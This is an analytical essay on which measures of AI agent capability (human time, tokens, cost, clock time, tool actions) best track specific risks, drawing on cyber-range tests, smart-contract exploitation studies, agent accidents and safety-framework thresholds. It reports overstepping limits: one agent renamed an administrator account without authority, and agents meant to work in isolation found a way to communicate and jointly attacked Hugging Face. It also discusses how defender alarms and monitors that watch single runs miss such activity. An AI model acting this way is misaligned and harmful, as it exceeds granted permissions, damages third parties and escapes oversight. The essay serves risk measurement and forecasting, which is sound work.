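Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that one more hour of time horizon, or one more point on a benchmark, always represents the same gain in ability. Without equal steps, he argues, we can tell that one model is better than another, but not how much better, or whether progress is accelerating.

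His main example is METR's own data. The share of tasks that models complete has risen roughly linearly, while the time horizon has grown exponentially. The two measures carry almost the same information, because each additional 6 percentage points of score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

Treating the time horizon as a literal amount of ability leads to odd conclusions. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. On that reading, the 426-minute gain between these successive versions was larger than all progress up to Opus 4.5. The same happens with any quantity that doubles regularly, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

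Lewis suggests that the trend may be exponential because the time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially as the task gets harder. A mathematics student might take an hour to answer an exam question that would take an untrained person weeks of study, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human time grows this way, steady improvement in AI would produce exponential growth in the time horizon.

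One possible answer is that employers pay for time, so an agent that can do tasks twice as long may be twice as useful. Lewis considers this reasonable but points out that the link between task length and usefulness is loose. While horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software developers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up.

Forecasting a date doesn't require a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in capability. The forecast "agents will complete half of the week-long tasks in this suite by June" describes an event that either happens or doesn't. Converting time horizons to scores changes the shape of the curve but not the day it crosses the threshold. If each doubling of the time horizon adds 6 points, a straight line that rises by 20 points a year and an exponential that doubles every 3.6 months give the same forecast. A commenter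 on Lewis's essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* similarly argues that steady growth on Epoch AI's index and exponential growth in time horizons express the same progress in different units.

The reply works only where the two scales change together. A score can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through the scores eventually fails, while the time horizon can keep doubling. Beyond the longest tasks tested, the forecaster has to choose which curve to extend and can't tell from the data which is right.

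Lewis also questions whether progress accelerated in 2024, which affects the choice between a 3.6-month and a 7-month doubling time. Around then, models moved from METR's very short SWAA tasks to the longer HCAST tasks. If the HCAST tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, constant progress would look faster after the move. Epoch AI's index shows a similar acceleration, but its benchmarks also changed around that time. Lewis calls his evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. If he is right, the measured rate could change again as METR adds new kinds of tasks, even if AI development continues as before.

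Choosing the target is a separate problem, because a forecaster can extend a trend in hours or computing power to a threshold without showing that anything important happens there. Lewis notes that the AI Futures Project has considered 80% horizons from about 3 to 125 years as thresholds. The two ends are 5.4 doublings apart, or 19 months at the 3.6-month rate and 38 months at the 7-month rate. The uncertainty about the threshold is therefore about as large as the entire step from 40 to 2,000 hours.

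Lewis concludes that money is the least bad general measure because it is closer to what people care about. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends data on usage, investment and willingness to pay, although these respond more slowly to progress and are harder to measure. A trend in money still can't be extrapolated indefinitely. One reader who agreed with Lewis that revenue is a good measure pointed out that if its current trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

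## Matching the unit to the risk in deployment

No published study appears to have compared all five units with records of real incidents to see which gives the best warning. The choice of unit for a particular risk so far rests on argument and on a few evaluations and accidents, mostly from 2026. More people can afford to carry out an attack when agents are cheaper, but an agent at any price may cause an accident with a single wrong command.

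### Attacks on computer networks

AISI's hacking horizons come from small, self-contained tasks. To get closer to a real attack, AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where the agent starts with some access and has to work its way to a target. AISI left the ranges out of its horizon estimates because it had only two at the time.

One of the two is The Last Ones, the 20-hour attack that no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens. With budgets of up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI expected performance to keep improving with larger budgets.

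AISI divides this attack into 32 steps and reports how many of them each model completes for a given number of tokens. These steps are parts of the task, so an agent can't inflate the count by repeating itself, as it can with a count of the tool actions in its log. Counting steps also gives earlier warning than a success rate, which is zero for a model that always gets stuck at step 25 as well as for one that always gets stuck at step 3.

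AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the time and cost of the successful runs.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | none | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
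| Median clock time | | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median run cost | | $429 | $168 |

Both Astra models succeed every time, so they differ in run cost and clock time but not in success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 40% of the money and 36% of the time that GPT-6 Astra did. Neither measure can be used to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and so has no cost or time per success. Human time is therefore more useful while agents still fail at some of the tasks, and run cost and clock time become more useful once they stop failing.

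Human time is harder to establish for a network like Zero Energy, because nobody knew the shortest attack route in advance. When designers plant a route, they can time an expert who follows it. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, but an attacker might need far more or far less time.

Someone with $10,000 could make about 60 attempts at $168 a run. Most criminals could already have afforded the earlier price of $429, so the fall in price probably changes the risk less than the fall in clock time does. If an attack starts at 6 p.m. on a Monday, a 42.6-hour run ends early on Wednesday afternoon, after the company's staff have had all of Tuesday to notice it. A 15.4-hour run ends at about 9:30 on Tuesday morning. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

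The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the $168 is not the cost of an attack through the public version.

With defenders present, the number of tool actions would matter too, because each action may leave a trace. If, for example, each action had a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack, an attack of 500 actions would go unnoticed 61% of the time and one of 2,000 actions 14% of the time. An agent tested without defenders has no reason to limit its actions, so the action counts in test logs may be higher than a careful attack would need. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

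AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected its Zero Energy test "to hold for a lot longer". AISI did not foresee how soon models would pass it, even though horizons on its shorter tasks had been doubling every few months. A trend in hours on small tasks is therefore a weak guide to when an agent will complete a whole attack.

### What an attack could take

Run cost measures only what an attacker spends. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published a study that also counted the proceeds. They had agents attack simulated copies of 405 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Real attackers had robbed all of these contracts between 2020 and 2025. On contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found exploits worth $4.6 million in total.

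The simulated proceeds had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, much faster than any time horizon. But proceeds depend on both the agent's skill and how much money each contract holds. Suppose an agent can rob nine contracts that hold $10,000 each, and its successor can also rob a tenth that holds $1 million. Successes rise from nine to ten, but proceeds rise about twelvefold. A few rich targets can therefore produce a steep trend in dollars that may end once agents can rob them.

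Dollars are still the right unit for deciding whether an attack pays. The researchers also had agents search 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of $218. At half the cost, the profit would have been $1,956, about nine times as large. Close to the break-even point, a modest fall in token prices can therefore make an unprofitable attack profitable, and a chart of time horizons would not show the change.

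The method suits theft because the target has a price. The harm from an attack on a hospital or power grid is much harder to state in dollars, and the attacker may not be seeking money.

### Automated AI research

AI companies can observe how well agents do their own staff's work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's staff gave agents research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and the agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

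Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the weak area as complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6, success falls from 79% to 25% when a task becomes about 16 times as long, for example from half an hour to eight hours. If the serving tasks took people twice as long as the monitoring tasks, length would account for only about a quarter of the gap between their success rates. A manager at OpenAI would therefore learn more about an agent's chances from the kind of task than from its length.

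Human time is better at predicting the pace of improvement. On the same curve, the rise from 23% to 46% over the seven months from March to October corresponds to about 1.7 doublings of the horizon, or one about every four months, which is close to METR's recent figures. This agreement depends on the curve's slope, which comes from METR's suite. With a slope of 0.3, the same rise would mean a doubling every two months. OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved.

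The levels differ, however. The same calculation puts the 50% horizon for this work at a little over two hours in October, while Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours on METR's software tasks by early March. Part of the difference may come from what counts as success, since a research task can fail for reasons no automatic test would catch.

Whether a person had to step in also matters. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention over six months. Counting those tasks as successes would measure what people and agents achieve together. For a forecast of automated research, the evaluator should record the number of interventions alongside the human time.

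Measures of consumption, such as spending and running time, are less informative. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen gives $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, an eight-hour day of human work costs $1,200. The median researcher's agents therefore cost twice as much as a human engineer, but this does not show that they do the work of two. eWeek similarly objects that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent runtime produces 3.1 times as much science. OpenAI's staff did run more experiments, but they also had more computing power.

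A more direct approach is to measure how much human work an agent saves. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

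Active human time is different from both the time horizon and clock time. It counts only the hours a person spends working, so a forecast of faster AI progress must also include time spent waiting for experiments.

### Judgment and messy work

Most of these figures describe work that is fairly easy to check. Research also requires judgment, such as deciding which question to pursue. Developers improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with a new research direction.

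In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that depend on judgment. Models did worse than people on one of them, scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design task, on which no model produced anything METR's staff found useful, shows a limit of the time horizon. If every attempt fails, METR's method cannot find a 50% point, whether the task would take a person a day or a month. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks but said much more work was needed.

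In 2025, Kwa and colleagues scored METR's longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the agent can make an irreversible mistake, whether its surroundings change while it works and whether it has to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 signs, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

Each additional sign of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. Extrapolating to a research paper, messiness would lower the success rate by at least 46 points, although no task in the data was messy enough to test this. Success improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, so messiness seems to shorten the horizon more than it slows its growth.

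The way evaluators score the work can matter just as much. In August 2025, METR tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real programming tasks, checking its code with both automatic tests and human review. The agent passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its code was ready to use. METR estimated that even the code that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take for the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison still shows that a horizon based on automatic tests can overstate how much work an agent saves people.

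### Accidents in ordinary use

An agent can cause an accident in a short run or a long one. The risk depends more on how many of its actions change something outside the agent, and on whether anyone can undo those changes. Wang and colleagues count external changes as one component of a run's length, alongside tokens, tool calls and clock time.

The main example is the 22-minute, 98-action run in which an agent waited for a reply from the wrong colleague. Two of its actions had outside effects. The agent first renamed the administrator account it was using to match the colleague it had been told to contact. It had no authority to change accounts, and it never restored the name. It later sent the message to the wrong colleague. Tokens, minutes or total actions would mostly measure the waiting.

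The total number of actions can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose each action with outside effects has a 1% chance of doing harm. With two such actions, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 2%. Using all 98 actions in the same formula would give 63%.

A company can't reduce this risk just by restoring a saved copy of the agent's state after an error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to the point before the error would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In the example, the account would have stayed renamed. An agent that starts again from a saved state may also repeat actions that already took effect, including payments.

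Clock time is useful here because it measures how long an error goes unnoticed. In the typical failed run, the gap between the original error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. At that proportion, an error would stay hidden for about 15 minutes in a 22-minute run and almost seven hours in a ten-hour run. The longer delay would give the agent more time to build on its mistake and other people more time to rely on it.

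Some accidents involve no agent action. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter at the model's host stopped the run, and the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had written. No measure of the agent's work would reveal this fault.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their data can't show how often ordinary runs do harm. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy gives a rough idea of the exposure, estimating that 0.8% of the tool actions by its outside customers' agents appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the invented shop repair, with 60 actions per run, would average about one irreversible action every two runs.

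Repeating the repair at a thousand shops wouldn't make the task longer by METR's measure, but it would involve about 480 irreversible actions and make an insurer's exposure a thousand times as large.

An average like this can mislead because irreversible actions differ in how much harm they can do. Sending a customer a confusing email and deleting a company's only copy of its customer database each count as one action. A useful log would record which system each action changed, whether the agent had permission and whether someone could reverse the change.

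### Many agents at once

All five units usually describe one agent on one task. In July 2026, OpenAI ran hacking tests with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some found a way to communicate, and a group of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

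The activity looks modest per agent, averaging about 58 messages and files. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed roughly 17,600 attack actions from their logs, or about 25 for each of the 700 agents, which is fewer than in the invented shop repair. A monitor that raised an alarm only for unusually long individual runs could have missed most of the activity.

Adding up the runs gives a better idea of the scale but leaves out cooperation between agents. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked their own tasks on experiments that would inform the group. One agent handed out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to it.

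A forecaster therefore can't tell from one agent's time horizon what a communicating group can do. Total tokens or total cost is a better guide, because the figures for separate runs can be added together. But these totals can overstate what the group can do, since a hundred agents that repeat the same failed experiment consume as much as a hundred that divide the work. An evaluator should report the total along with the number of agents and whether they could communicate.

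Running more copies of an agent raises the expected number of harmful events, even if the copies don't cooperate. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one run out of 10,000. A company that runs it 20 times a day would expect one such event every 500 days. If the company ran 1,200 copies of the same agent, each 20 times a day on tasks of the same length, it would expect more than two a day.

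Oversight also costs more as the total grows. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read in full, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their investigation, including some experiments, used about $400,000 in credits for running models. A budget for deploying many agents should include the cost of investigating what they did.

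### The units in safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities at which they will take extra precautions. A forecaster who wants to predict when a model will reach one of these thresholds has to find out what unit the threshold uses, but often it doesn't use one.

For example, a model meets OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" hacking ability if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify hours, tokens or dollars, but its first condition sets the number of human interventions at zero.

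Other thresholds have used some of the five units.

| Framework | Threshold | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A checkpoint at a wide range of software tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours | Human time |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months | Clock time |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Automation of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same total cost | Cost ratio of about 1 |

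OpenAI's 2025 threshold uses the clock time a whole company needs to make progress, so an agent's running time is a poor guide to it. DeepMind's condition depends on prices as well as ability. If agents could replace a research team but cost twice as much, they would not meet it. With prices falling fivefold a year, they would meet it about five months later without becoming more capable. None of the three thresholds counts tokens or tool actions.

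When a threshold has no unit, a forecaster can choose a test to represent it and predict when a model will pass. Zero Energy has been used this way for hacking. Constantin reports that AISI considered the Zero Energy results to support OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the Critical level. But Zero Energy is one simulated network without defenders, while the first part of OpenAI's definition refers to many real systems. A forecast should state how many networks a model has to break into and under what conditions, because the predicted date could depend heavily on these details.

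### Which unit fits which risk

| Risk | Main unit | Second unit | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a network | Human time, with the token budget stated | Clock time | Active defenders, and whether attackers can get a model without safeguards |
| Theft of funds | Money taken minus run cost | Tokens per successful theft | A few rich targets can dominate the trend |
| Automated AI research | Human time, separately for each kind of work | Clock time, including experiments | Judgment, and help from people during the task |
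| Accidents in ordinary use | Tool actions with outside effects | Clock time until someone notices | One action can do more harm than thousands of others |
| Many agents at once | Total tokens or total cost | Total tool actions | Cooperation between agents, and duplicated work |
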